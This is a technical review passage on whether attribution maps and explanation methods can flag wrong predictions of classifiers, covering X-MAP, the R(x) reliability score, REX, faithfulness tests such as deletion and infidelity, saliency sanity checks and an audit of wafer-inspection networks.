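X-MAP won in only one of the six comparisons, on logistic regression's spam predictions. There, a threshold that caught 95% of the wrong spam predictions would also have flagged only 9% of the correct ones. The winning version replaced the topic shares with a measure of how evenly the evidence was spread among similar topics.

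On messages labelled legitimate, X-MAP did worse with all three classifiers, by 0.06 to 0.14. Zhang and colleagues explain that spam that gets past a filter often lacks strong, coherent signs of spam. It can also draw on the same topics as ordinary messages. The same difficulty arises when a factory network labels a part as sound.

### Accepting rejected messages again

Zhang and colleagues propose a second use for X-MAP, which doesn't require it to outperform confidence. An uncertainty score first rejects doubtful messages, using a threshold that catches 95% of the classifier's errors. This also rejects many messages that the classifier labeled correctly, so X-MAP then accepts the rejected messages whose topics fit the profile for the predicted class.

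The published rates and counts for the version based on topic shares give these totals:

| Classifier | Rejected at first | Errors among them | Still rejected after X-MAP | Errors among them | Share of all errors still caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1,463 | 506 | 482 | 428 | 80% |
| Support vector machine | 3,243 | 188 | 512 | 88 | 44% |
| Naive Bayes | 3,485 | 281 | 233 | 67 | 23% |

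This works well with logistic regression, where the share of rejected messages that are errors rises from 35% to 89% and a reviewer has only a third as many messages to check. But with the support vector machine, X-MAP accepts 53% of the errors that the first step caught, and with naive Bayes it accepts 76%.

Zhang and colleagues measure the benefit by subtracting the errors accepted from the correct predictions recovered. For naive Bayes, this gives 3,038 − 214 = 2,824 "correct fixes", even though the combined system now misses more than three quarters of the classifier's errors. The calculation weights a missed error and an unnecessary review equally. If a missed phishing message did as much harm as 15 unnecessary reviews, the 214 accepted errors would outweigh the 3,038 reviews saved.

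A simpler way to review fewer messages is to require the first step to catch fewer errors. The last few errors usually take the most extra review to catch, as in Gogulapati's photographs. Requiring the first step to catch 95% of errors therefore creates much of the excess that X-MAP then removes. For naive Bayes, a fair test would compare the 233 messages that remain after X-MAP with the 233 messages with the lowest confidence. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many errors the second group contains, but it could well be more than 67, since the uncertainty scores ranked that classifier's errors better than X-MAP did.

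## Disagreement among models and among explanation methods

Developers often train several models for a task before choosing one, so the attribution map of a second, equally accurate model can also serve as a reference. They can also compare the maps that different methods, such as Grad-CAM and LIME, compute for a single model. Neither comparison needs an outline or a collection of earlier correct predictions. But two maps can differ for many reasons even when the prediction is right, so a mismatch may be better evidence about the explanation than about whether the label is correct.

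### Why equally accurate models give different reasons

Two models with identical labels can have completely different gradient-based maps, because labels only loosely constrain a model's underlying scores. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves this for any classifier with two classes. Suppose a classifier approves a loan when its score is above zero, and consider any unrelated smooth function that stays within fixed limits. Adding a large enough constant to the function wherever the classifier approves, and subtracting it wherever the classifier refuses, produces a second model with the same labels. Adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change a function's slope, so the second model has the unrelated function's gradients everywhere except close to the boundary between approval and refusal.

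Large differences also occur in practice. Black and colleagues trained hundreds of networks on German Credit, a small dataset of loan applicants, and changed only the random starting point. They compared the networks' attribution maps, which for data in tables are lists with one score per feature. Two networks' maps of the same applicant shared 27% of their five most important features on average, compared with 20% for one network's maps of two different applicants. Maps were much steadier on a larger dataset about income, where two networks shared 83%.

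*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) attributes such differences mainly to the type of model. A linear model adds up weighted features, so the SHAP score of feature $j$ is its weight times the feature's difference from its average, $w_j(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$, regardless of the other features' values. A tree-based model splits the data at a series of thresholds and can learn interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another.

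Suppose a borrower's reliability is $3s + 2e + x + 5ex$, where $s$, $e$ and $x$ are savings, education and experience, measured from their averages and independent of each other. A linear model can learn everything except the last term. For an applicant one unit above average on all three, SHAP divides the 5 points from the interaction equally between education and experience:

| Feature | Linear model | Model with the interaction |
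|---|---|---|
| Savings | 3 | 3 |
| Education | 2 | 4.5 |
| Experience | 1 | 3.5 |

Both models approve the loan, but savings rank first in one model's explanation and last in the other's. The rank correlation between the two explanations is −0.5, where −1 would mean exactly reversed order. Each explanation is accurate for its own model. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) makes the related point that scoring explanations against one fixed answer favors the same explanation for models that weigh the features differently.

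Thackshanaramana's theorem generalises the example. If the true relationship contains at least one interaction, the SHAP scores of two tree models agree more closely on average than those of a tree model and a linear model, and more data never closes the gap. However, one step of the proof is weak, because Thackshanaramana infers that two tree models have the same SHAP scores from the fact that they give the same labels. By that reasoning, a tree model and a linear model that give the same labels would also have the same SHAP scores, and there would be no gap. The step works only if the tree models also converge on the same underlying scores.

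The measurements don't depend on the proof. Across 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons, all on cases where the models agreed on the label, 35.4% of the rank correlations were below 0.5. The average was 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and logistic regression, which is linear. A smaller test added neural networks:

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
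|---|---|---|
| Two linear | 0.83 | 7% |
| Two tree-based | 0.72 | 10% |
| Two neural | 0.55 | 34% |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.53 | 40% |
| Neural and tree-based | 0.51 | 49% |
| Linear and neural | 0.51 | 47% |

Two neural networks agree hardly more than a neural network and a tree model do, so the type of model explains little of the disagreement for neural networks. Thackshanaramana regards another experiment as the central result, in which XGBoost, a tree-based method, ranked the features exactly the same way when retrained with a different random seed. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so the two models were probably identical.

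### The reliability score R(x)

To find the individual cases where explanations are unsettled, Thackshanaramana averages the rank correlation $\rho$ over all pairs of $k$ models:

$$R(x) = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \rho\big(\varphi_i(x), \varphi_j(x)\big)$$

Here $\varphi_i(x)$ is the list of SHAP scores from model $i$ for case $x$. Above 0.7, an institution can report the explanation with confidence. Between 0.5 and 0.7, it should call the explanation tentative. Below 0.5, it should not present any single model's explanation as the official reason, and it can send the case to a person.

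The paper's example is a defendant whom five models all classify as likely to reoffend. SHAP ranks prior convictions first for XGBoost and age first for logistic regression. Thackshanaramana reports a rank correlation of 0.30 between the two explanations and an $R(x)$ of 0.38, which would send the case to a person. But the listed SHAP scores give a correlation of roughly 0.6 to 0.7, because the top two features only swap places and the other features' ranks change little.

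$R(x)$ also depends on which models are compared. Four of the five models were tree-based, so six of the ten pairs compared two tree-based models. The average score was 0.57, and leaving out logistic regression would raise it to 0.68 without changing the other four models' predictions.

To test the score, $R(x)$, Thackshanaramana computed it from four models and checked whether the fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs. It agreed in 89.2% of cases where $R(x)$ was above 0.7 and 34.1% of cases where it was below 0.5. These figures come from the datasets used to set the cut-offs, so they may be too favourable. Thackshanaramana also did not compare $R(x)$ with the true labels, so the test does not show whether predictions with low scores are more often wrong.

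$R(x)$ may not help much in flagging errors. It exists only where all the models agree on the label, which was 68.3% of cases. With two classes, at least one model must be wrong in each of the other cases, and comparing labels is enough to find those without any explanation maps. Thackshanaramana also suggests that explanations disagree mostly near a decision boundary. If so, low scores may well be more common among errors, but the margin would identify many of the same cases.

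Black and colleagues' selective ensemble compares only its models' labels. It answers if a clear majority agree (at least nine when there are ten models) and otherwise withholds the answer. On German Credit, it withheld 29% of its answers. The published averages imply that a simple majority vote would have been wrong in about 42% of those cases, compared with 19% of the rest. The ensemble is designed to give consistent answers, and all ten models can agree on a wrong label. Still, label disagreement helped pick out errors on this dataset, which no one has shown for $R(x)$.

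### Stable maps and accurate predictions

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, compared the consistency of explanation maps against prediction error. They used six image networks to predict people's authenticity ratings for 1,367 AI-generated pictures. For each network, they kept the pretrained layers fixed and trained ten versions of a small add-on that turns the layers' output into a rating.

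The Grad-CAM maps were similar within one architecture, with average correlations from 0.78 to 0.99, but agreed much less between architectures. With a method that masks small squares of the image, the average correlation between architectures was near zero, except for 0.35 between VGG16 and VGG19, which have almost the same design. Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that the explanations are not identifiable, so a model's success at predicting human judgments does not establish which parts of a picture people relied on. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cautions, however, that low agreement between maps does not prove that two models work differently.

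The VGG networks had some of the most stable maps, at 0.99, but they had mainly learned to predict image quality, which is closely related to people's authenticity ratings. With the effect of quality removed, the VGG predictions had almost no correlation with the ratings (0.01 and 0.03), compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for the other networks. A check for stable maps would therefore have passed the two networks that relied most on image quality instead of authenticity.

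On single images, a map's consistency was also only weakly correlated with the prediction error. None of the correlations was statistically significant, and the two that Re Depaolini and Hasson highlight as having the expected direction were only −0.14. This test covered versions of the same network, so disagreement between architectures might still predict errors better. The extra models were more useful for improving predictions. Averaging all 60 reduced the typical error to 6.0 points on a 100-point scale, from 7.0 for the best single architecture.

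### Several methods for one model

Explanation methods can disagree even when the model is the same. *Rethinking Explainer Trust* (Somani and Prasad) compared explanation maps for one image classifier on a standard collection of photographs and found that the IoU between Grad-CAM and LIME was often below 0.4. This is partly because the maps differ in shape: Grad-CAM produces smooth blobs, while LIME marks whole patches. Somani and Prasad treat agreement as a sign that an explanation is stable, without assuming that it is correct.

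Disagreement between explanation methods could still be a sign of error. *XALIGN* (2026) explains that LIME and two versions of SHAP rest on different assumptions, and may diverge where data are sparse, features interact or the decision boundary curves sharply. Models probably make more errors there too.

The best evidence for this comes from a pilot study of malaria parasites in blood samples, *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026). The classifier was right in 89.5% of cases where Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP all supported its prediction, and in 73.8% of cases where none did. So 26% of the unsupported predictions were wrong, which could make them worth flagging in a hospital. However, the model's confidence already contained most of this information. Adding agreement to confidence raised the failure-detection AUROC by 0.024, a statistically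 significant but small gain that nobody has yet confirmed on outside data.

### Withholding a prediction because its explanation is poor

A system can also judge the quality of an explanation directly. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, present REX, which withholds a prediction if its explanation is poor, however confident the model is. It works in four steps:

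1. People rate a sample of explanations as good or poor.
2. The software measures each explanation's faithfulness and its stability, meaning how similar it remains when the same method runs again.
3. A support vector machine learns to predict the rating from the attribution scores and these two measures.
4. If the predicted quality of a new explanation is below a threshold, the system withholds both the explanation and the prediction.

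Raters can also mark individual features whose scores look wrong. The software then makes extra training examples by slightly changing scores that should not affect the rating, such as the wrong scores in an explanation that people rated as good. This improved the results by about 0.02.

The table compares REX with four simpler rules. AUROC here measures how well a rule separates good explanations from poor ones, not right predictions from wrong ones. PASTA is an earlier method that learns from human ratings alone.

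| Rule | Breast cancer surgery | Sleep or waking | Income | Football shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REX | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Model's confidence | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Unusual input | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Unusual explanation | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| PASTA | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

In the first three columns, a formula replaced the human raters. An explanation counted as good if it was not among the 10% least faithful or the 10% least stable, and if its scores mostly matched a list of features that should or should not matter. REX's high scores in these columns are unsurprising because its inputs, the attribution scores and the faithfulness and stability measures, contained all the information that determined the rating.

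The football column is a fairer test. A model estimated the chance that a shot would become a goal, and five people rated each explanation. Stradiotti and colleagues removed unreliable raters and explanations on which raters disagreed widely, leaving 718 explanations. REX was clearly better than the other rules, but its score of 0.64 is modest, especially since the disputed cases had been removed.

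The score of 0.24 for sleep is far below 0.5, so poor explanations tended to accompany confident predictions. Using confidence in reverse would score 0.76, almost the same as REX. A system that withheld predictions with poor explanations would therefore send an expert many confident predictions, most of which would be correct if confidence tracks accuracy on these data.

Stradiotti and colleagues acknowledge that REX does not aim to improve accuracy and suggest combining it with a rule that rejects uncertain predictions. They could have checked whether the model's estimates were worse when its explanations were poor, since the football data include whether each shot became a goal, but they report no such comparison.

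Explanation quality had little to do with correctness in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), which tested language models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. Explanations computed by separate methods were about equally faithful for right and wrong answers. The same was true when the models explained their own answers, except for Claude 4.6. Its explanations were much more faithful when it was right, although adding worked examples to the prompt removed most of the difference.

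### Recomputing the explanation instead

If an explanation is poor because the software only approximated it, a more accurate calculation may fix it. Exact SHAP scores require running the model on every combination of features, which means 4,096 runs for 12 features and about 288 quadrillion for 58. Training a second network to predict the scores in one step is faster, but some of its predictions are far off.

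Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, detect these bad explanations in two ways. They measure how much the scores vary across an ensemble of 20 fast networks, or they train another network to predict the error. For doubtful cases, the software computes a second explanation from a limited number of model runs and mixes the two:

$$\text{new explanation} = \lambda \times \text{fast} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{sampled}$$

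It chooses $\lambda$ separately for groups of cases with similar uncertainty, to bring the mixture as close as possible to a more careful calculation. If $\lambda$ is 0.25, a word that scores 0.2 in the fast explanation and 0.6 in the sampled one gets a new score of 0.5.

The detection step worked well on a dataset of toxic and harmless texts, where the average squared error of the fast explanations was 0.032 overall but below 0.007 for the half that the software rated most certain. The improvement was smaller for news articles, from 0.032 to 0.025.

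Recomputing an explanation can prevent a false alarm caused by a badly computed map, but it cannot correct a wrong prediction because it never changes the label. It would be sensible to recompute a doubtful explanation first and call a person only if a problem remains. REX would send the case to a person straight away, even if a few more model runs would have solved the problem.

### When protecting the reader also protects the decision

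All these checks mainly protect people who read the explanation, especially when they act on it. Thackshanaramana examined 200 people for whom XGBoost and logistic regression predicted the same income class. Sex was consistently among the top three features for logistic regression, but not for XGBoost. An auditor looking for discrimination could therefore clear one model and question the other, and a low $R(x)$ would be a reason not to rely on a single explanation. Someone refused a loan faces a similar problem if they use the stated reason to decide what to change before applying again.

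Checking explanations improves the final decision in fewer situations. If a reviewer uses the explanation to decide whether to accept a label, withholding a misleading explanation may prevent a mistake. Sending the case to a person helps if poor or conflicting explanations are more common among the model's errors than among its correct predictions, as in the malaria study, and if that person is more accurate than the model on those cases. If neither condition is known to hold, the system can withhold the explanation, keep the label, and use confidence to decide which cases need review.

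## How faithful attribution maps are to the classifier

Every flagging method described so far needs a map that shows what the classifier used. A map that fails at this can still look convincing. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, give the example of a credit-scoring model that has learned to give everyone in one ethnic group a low score. Most people in that group also have low incomes. Methods such as LIME explain a classifier by fitting a simpler model to it, and a simpler model that used only income could match the classifier's scores well. The explanation for a refusal would then be income rather than ethnicity.

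A loan officer would find that explanation plausible, but it is false. An explanation that named ethnicity would be faithful but look wrong, because ethnicity should play no part in the decision. Software that compared explanations with the expected evidence would flag only the faithful one, so the biased decision would go unflagged if the explanation method produced the false one.

Since nobody can judge faithfulness by looking at a map, researchers test it by changing the input or the network and measuring what happens.

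### Tests that change the input

These tests remove features from the input and record how the classifier's score for its predicted class changes. Let $s(x)$ be that score for the input $x$. The tests remove a feature by replacing it with a baseline, such as black or a blurred copy of the image. Let $x^{\setminus S}$ be the input without the features in a set $S$, and $x^{S}$ the input with only those features.

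Deletion removes features one after another, starting with those that the map scores highest. If the map is faithful, the classifier's score should fall quickly, so the area under the curve should be small. Insertion starts from an empty input and adds features in the same order, so a faithful map should give a large area. If $f$ is the share of features removed or added,

$$\text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 s(x^{\setminus \text{top } f})\,df \qquad \text{Insertion} = \int_0^1 s(x^{\text{top } f})\,df$$

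Comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from research on text. They use a single set $R$, such as the ten highest-scoring words:

$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}) \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

High comprehensiveness means that the classifier depended on the highlighted words. Lower sufficiency is better because it means that those words alone are nearly enough to produce the score.

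The other two tests use the map's values as well as their order. Infidelity treats the map $\varphi$ as a forecast. It subtracts a random change $I$ from the input, calculates the drop in score that the map predicts, and squares the difference between the predicted and the actual drop:

$$\text{Infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(\varphi^\top I - \left[s(x) - s(x - I)\right]\right)^2\right]$$

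Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, only require the forecast to rise and fall with the actual drop. They remove many sets of features, all of the same size, and correlate each set's total on the map with the drop it causes:

$$\text{Faithfulness correlation} = \mathrm{corr}_{S}\left(\sum_{i \in S} \varphi_i,\; s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S})\right)$$

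They warn that the estimate may be inaccurate because software can try only a sample of the possible sets of cells. A 14-by-14 map has about 18 quadrillion sets of ten cells.

The result of each test also depends on the baseline. Bhatt and colleagues list several proposed baselines, including an input that the model scores near zero, the average of the training data, and a fill produced by a generative model. A black square on an X-ray removes the tissue underneath, but it also makes the image unlike anything in the training data, which alone may lower the score.

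### How one map can pass and fail

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, constructed a small example in which the tests conflict. A model has four features and gives these scores:

| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| All four | 20 |
| All except 1 | 8 |
| All except 2 | 17 |
| All except 3 | 18 |
| All except 4 | 19 |
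| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |
| One or none | 0 |

Map A gives the four features values of 12, 3, 2 and 1. These equal the drops in score when each feature is removed from the full set, so if the random changes remove one feature at a time, map A has an infidelity of 0, the best possible value. But keeping only the two features with the highest values reduces the score from 20 to 1, so the map's sufficiency is 19, close to the worst possible value of 20.

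The next table compares map A with two others. Map B gives the features 2, 4, 3 and 1, and map C gives them 2, 1, 4 and 3. Shanklin and colleagues calculated infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and the other rows follow from the same scores. Bold type marks the best map on each test.

| Test | Better if | Map A | Map B | Map C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Low | **0** | 25.5 | 28 |
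| Correlation, removing one feature at a time | High | **1.00** | −0.10 | −0.36 |
| Deletion | Low | **6.0** | 8.0 | 7.25 |
| Insertion | High | 7.5 | **9.0** | 8.25 |
| Sufficiency | Low | 19 | **13** | 14 |
| Comprehensiveness | High | 14 | 15 | **19** |

The conflict arises because the features interact. Removing feature 1 from the full set lowers the score by 12 points, yet features 1 and 2 alone contribute only 1 point. The model is otherwise ordinary, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

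Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts arise because an attribution map is a list of numbers that can be interpreted in several ways. It could mean that removing feature 1 would lower the classifier's score by 12 points, that the classifier depends on the highest-scoring features, or that those features are enough to produce the result. Each test checks one of these interpretations. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight tests in a common form that specifies which altered inputs to try, what response counts as evidence for the map, and how to combine the responses. The tests differ in these choices, so more careful measurement would not make them agree, and someone has to choose a test that suits the purpose of the explanation.

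When US lenders refuse credit, they must send the applicant a notice stating the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit checks add 2.5. A method based on Shapley values, such as SHAP, splits the 4 points equally, 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names the late payments and the credit checks. Correcting either omitted factor would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either named one. If the lender's data on an omitted factor were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

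Removing one factor at a time can also mislead. If a short history and heavy use were both present, and each was enough to trigger the penalty, removing only one would leave the penalty in place, so neither would appear to matter.

The same problem can occur in a factory. Suppose a part has two cracks, and either one is enough for the network to classify it as defective. A map that marks only one crack has poor comprehensiveness, because the defect score stays high without that crack, but excellent sufficiency. A region check flags a prediction if its evidence lies in the wrong place, so it assumes that the classifier depended on the marked region. Deletion and comprehensiveness test this assumption most directly, but they underrate maps of images that contain more evidence than the classifier needs.

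### Using such a test to flag a single prediction

A test that removes the marked features can also serve as a flag, with no reference map or outline. In 2019, Jha, Raj and colleagues, in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a confidence score that works in three steps:

1. The software computes an attribution $A_j$ for each feature $x_j$ and turns the attributions into probabilities:

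$$P_j = \frac{|A_j / x_j|}{\sum_k |A_k / x_k|}$$

2. It makes many altered copies of the input, resetting features to a baseline with these probabilities.
3. It runs the classifier on the copies. The confidence is the share of copies that keep the original label.

Dividing by $x_j$ converts a contribution into a sensitivity. In a linear model with a baseline of zero, a feature contributes its weight times its value, so the division leaves the weight. For other models, Jha and colleagues show that this holds approximately if the linear part of each attribution dominates.

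Suppose an input has three features for which $|A_j/x_j|$ is 6, 3 and 1. The software chooses them with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If 45 of 100 copies keep the label, the confidence is 0.45. Concentrating on sensitive features saves time because changing most pixels of a large image has almost no effect.

For a network that recognises handwritten digits, 70% of ordinary digits had a confidence above 0.85, compared with 19% of clothing photographs and 26% of printed letters. A threshold of 0.85 would therefore reject most of the clothing and letters, but also 30% of the digits.

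The score also detects adversarial patches, which are stickers designed to make a network misclassify an image. In one example, a patch changed the network's label for a photograph of a sailing boat from "yawl" to "banana", and masking the pixels with the highest attributions often restored the correct label. *Self Improving Cyber Physical System Attribution Based Confidence ABC*, a poster about the method, reports that masking 0.4% of the attributions in such images changed nearly 80% of the labels.

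These results concern unfamiliar and attacked images. Jha and colleagues compare whole datasets and don't report a failure-detection AUROC, so this doesn't establish how well the score separates right from wrong predictions on ordinary images. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) still include the score among the confidence measures in their guide to arguing that an autonomous system is safe.

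A more basic difficulty with the score is that a label change after masking the marked pixels can validly be read in two ways. Jha and colleagues count it against the prediction, whereas under comprehensiveness the same drop in the classifier's score counts in favour of the map. The label may change because the map marked exactly the pixels that mattered, or because the decision was so fragile that masking almost any pixels would have changed it.

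An unchanged label is just as ambiguous, because the decision may rest on plenty of other evidence or the map may have marked pixels that the classifier ignored. In the second case, the prediction gets high confidence because its map is bad. The same doubt applies to the faithfulness score that Floreale and colleagues tried as an alternative trigger on insulators.

Further runs of the classifier can narrow down the cause. If masking the same number of random pixels also changes the label, the decision is fragile. If masking the map's top pixels has no effect but masking those chosen by another method does, the map has probably missed the pixels that matter to the classifier. If none of these masks changes the label, the evidence is probably spread widely. These tests don't show whether the label is correct, since a network can rely consistently on an irrelevant feature such as a stain.

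### Tests that change the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested mapping methods by damaging the network instead of the image. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the map at each stage. Once every layer has been randomized, the network has lost everything it learned, so a map that has hardly changed can't have shown what the network had learned.

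They applied this test to Inception v3, a large network for photographs, and to small networks for digits and clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which ignores negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by Grad-CAM's. The maps from both failing methods stayed the same however much of the network was random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a trained network.

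For some methods, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies them by the pixel values. When the comparison included the signs of the scores, similarity between the original and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the researchers randomized the top layers. The maps remained similar when the comparison ignored the signs, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomization because it came from the pixel values.

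Even Grad-CAM's pass is not clear-cut. By one of the four similarity measures, its maps on Inception v3 changed the least, along with those of the two methods that failed.

In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks learned nothing general about what digits look like, so their accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. Grad-CAM's maps became more fragmented, as they should. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit, so someone looking at the map would have thought the network recognised it.

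If a method fails these tests, that is a good reason not to use it for flagging, because its maps would look the same for a sound network and a broken one. Passing is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that the map depends on the weights, not that it marks what the classifier used in a particular image.

Later researchers also questioned the failures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed. The likely reason is that in a photograph of a single object, a faithful map and an edge detector mark mostly the same pixels, so a method can seem not to depend on the network even when it does. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method compared passed on a small network trained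 on synthetic images.

### Tests with a known answer

Ordinary photographs have no correct attribution map to compare with, so researchers can design a task in which they know which part of the image determines the label.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* put a digit and a shape in the same image, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. Similarly, in the planted shortcut experiment from *Introduction to Computer Vision* described earlier, the Grad-CAM map peaked on the planted marker whenever there was one.

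That result is less conclusive than it seems, because the map usually peaked in the same place even without a marker. The network may have used the marker's absence there as evidence, but a method that highlights the same place in every image would produce the same results. Varying the marker's position between images would rule this out.

Planted patches have also exposed failures, both in the ordinary maps that Bacha and George tested and in FullGrad.

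Explanations can also be checked against the weights of a logistic regression model, which show exactly how each feature affects the output. Potyka and colleagues did this and found that LIME, SHAP and a third method, SILO, could all give unfaithful explanations even for such a simple model, although LIME was fairly reliable overall.

Tests with known answers give the most direct evidence of faithfulness, but they use unusually clear cases. A network that relies entirely on one marker is easier to explain than one that combines faint texture, shape and brightness across a metal surface, so an attribution method that works on the first may fail on the second.

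### An audit of industrial inspection models

Jia and colleagues measured faithfulness on real inspection tasks. They trained four networks to recognise defect patterns on semiconductor wafers, using 64-by-64-pixel images from the public WM-811K collection. ResNet18 (with an attention module) and DenseNet121 are convolutional networks. ViT-Tiny is a vision transformer in which all image patches can exchange information with each other. Swin-Tiny is a transformer that processes small windows and gradually merges them, so its last layer is a grid like that of a convolutional network.

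They used Grad-CAM for every network except ViT-Tiny. For that network they used Attention Rollout, which estimates how much each patch contributes to the output by combining the attention weights $\bar{A}$ of all layers:

$$R^{(\ell)} = \left(0.5\,\bar{A}^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I\right) R^{(\ell-1)}$$

Here $R^{(\ell)}$ is the result up to layer $\ell$, and the identity matrix $I$ represents information that passes through a layer unchanged.

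They also tested all four networks with RISE, which needs no access to the inside of the network. It hides random parts of the image 4,000 times and averages the masks $m$, giving more weight to those that left the confidence $p$ high:

$$\text{RISE map} = \frac{1}{4000}\sum_{m} p(x \odot m)\, m$$

A second dataset, MVTec AD, contains photographs of products and materials, which the networks classified as good or defective. Except in the last column, the table gives the deletion score, where lower is better. "Own map" means Grad-CAM or Attention Rollout.

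| Network | Wafers: own map | Wafers: own map, blur | Wafers: RISE | Products: own map | Products: RISE | Products: own map's IoU with defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.14 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

On the wafers, removing pixels in random order gave scores of 0.50 for ResNet18 and 0.51 for DenseNet121. Grad-CAM was therefore no better than chance on either network, although both classified about 96% of wafers correctly. ViT-Tiny was the least accurate of the four networks, but its map scored 0.22, compared with 0.48 for random order.

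Grad-CAM failed because its maps tended to mark the same areas whatever the defect. For ResNet18, nearly every map showed the same blob at the upper left, and DenseNet121's maps also tended to mark fixed areas. The maps barely correlated with the positions of the defects (0.04 and 0.02, compared with 0.32 for ViT-Tiny). A flagging system that compared such maps with those of earlier correct predictions would find nearly all of them normal. Checking whether the map stays the same after small changes to the image would not reveal the problem either, because a fixed blob is very stable.

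The poor results came from the mapping method rather than the networks. RISE found pixels that mattered in all four networks, and Grad-CAM scored only 0.49 when Jia and colleagues applied it to ViT-Tiny. However, RISE has an advantage in the deletion test because both RISE and the test work by blanking out pixels.

The ranking also depended on what replaced the pixels. The wafer results in the first column come from replacing them with the background value. When Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead, ViT-Tiny dropped from first to third and ResNet18 came first. They consider the background value more appropriate for wafers because blurring may leave part of the defect pattern in place.

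The order changed again on the product photographs, where Grad-CAM did better than RISE on the three networks with a grid-like last layer, and ViT-Tiny's own map had the worst deletion score of the four. These images were larger (256 by 256 pixels), and the networks had already been trained on a large collection of photographs. Image size may explain part of the difference, because Swin-Tiny's last grid has only 2 by 2 cells on the small wafer images, too few to isolate a scratch. The poor wafer results may therefore not apply to the larger factory photographs in the study by Dong and colleagues.

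ViT-Tiny's map also overlapped the real defects best on the product photographs, with an IoU of 0.24, so an engineer choosing a map by that overlap would have picked the one with the worst deletion score.

Predictions of "no defect" had some of the worst scores. On wafers without a defect pattern, deletion scores ranged from 0.59 for ViT-Tiny to 0.87 for DenseNet121, and Grad-CAM often produced a completely blank map. The test itself may be part of the problem, because removing pixels from a wafer without defects does not create a defect, so the network's prediction is unlikely to change however good the map is. Deletion is therefore a poor check on the maps for missed defects, which ΔIoU depends on.

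### Are transformers easier to explain?

A map of a transformer's attention weights might be more faithful than one reconstructed from gradients, because the transformer calculates those weights as part of every prediction. The audit supports this for wafers but not for product photographs.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes HiT, a transformer designed to be interpretable, and reports that HiT's attribution maps changed greatly when the researchers randomized its weights. The rank correlation between the new and original maps was low, though the Pearson correlation was higher.

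*Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues, 2025) compared a transformer's attention maps with a convolutional network's Grad-CAM maps on breast, lung and knee scans. A radiologist judged that the attention maps marked the right slice in 136 of 150 cases and the core of the lesion in 57, compared with 37 and 0 for Grad-CAM. The attention maps were much more plausible, but one person's judgement of where a map should point doesn't show what either network used to classify the scans. The product photographs are a reason not to assume that a plausible map is also faithful.

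Attention Rollout also doesn't work with flagging methods like ΔIoU, which compare the maps for "sound" and "defective". It estimates how much each patch contributes to the output as a whole, so it gives the same map for both classes.

### Why there is no general pass rate

No one knows what share of attribution maps is faithful. Each result above comes from a particular combination of network, mapping method, images and test, and changing any one of them can reverse the ranking. Tests such as deletion also have no agreed passing score. ViT-Tiny's 0.22 on wafers is clearly better than chance, but no one has established how low a score must be for a flag based on the map to be reliable.

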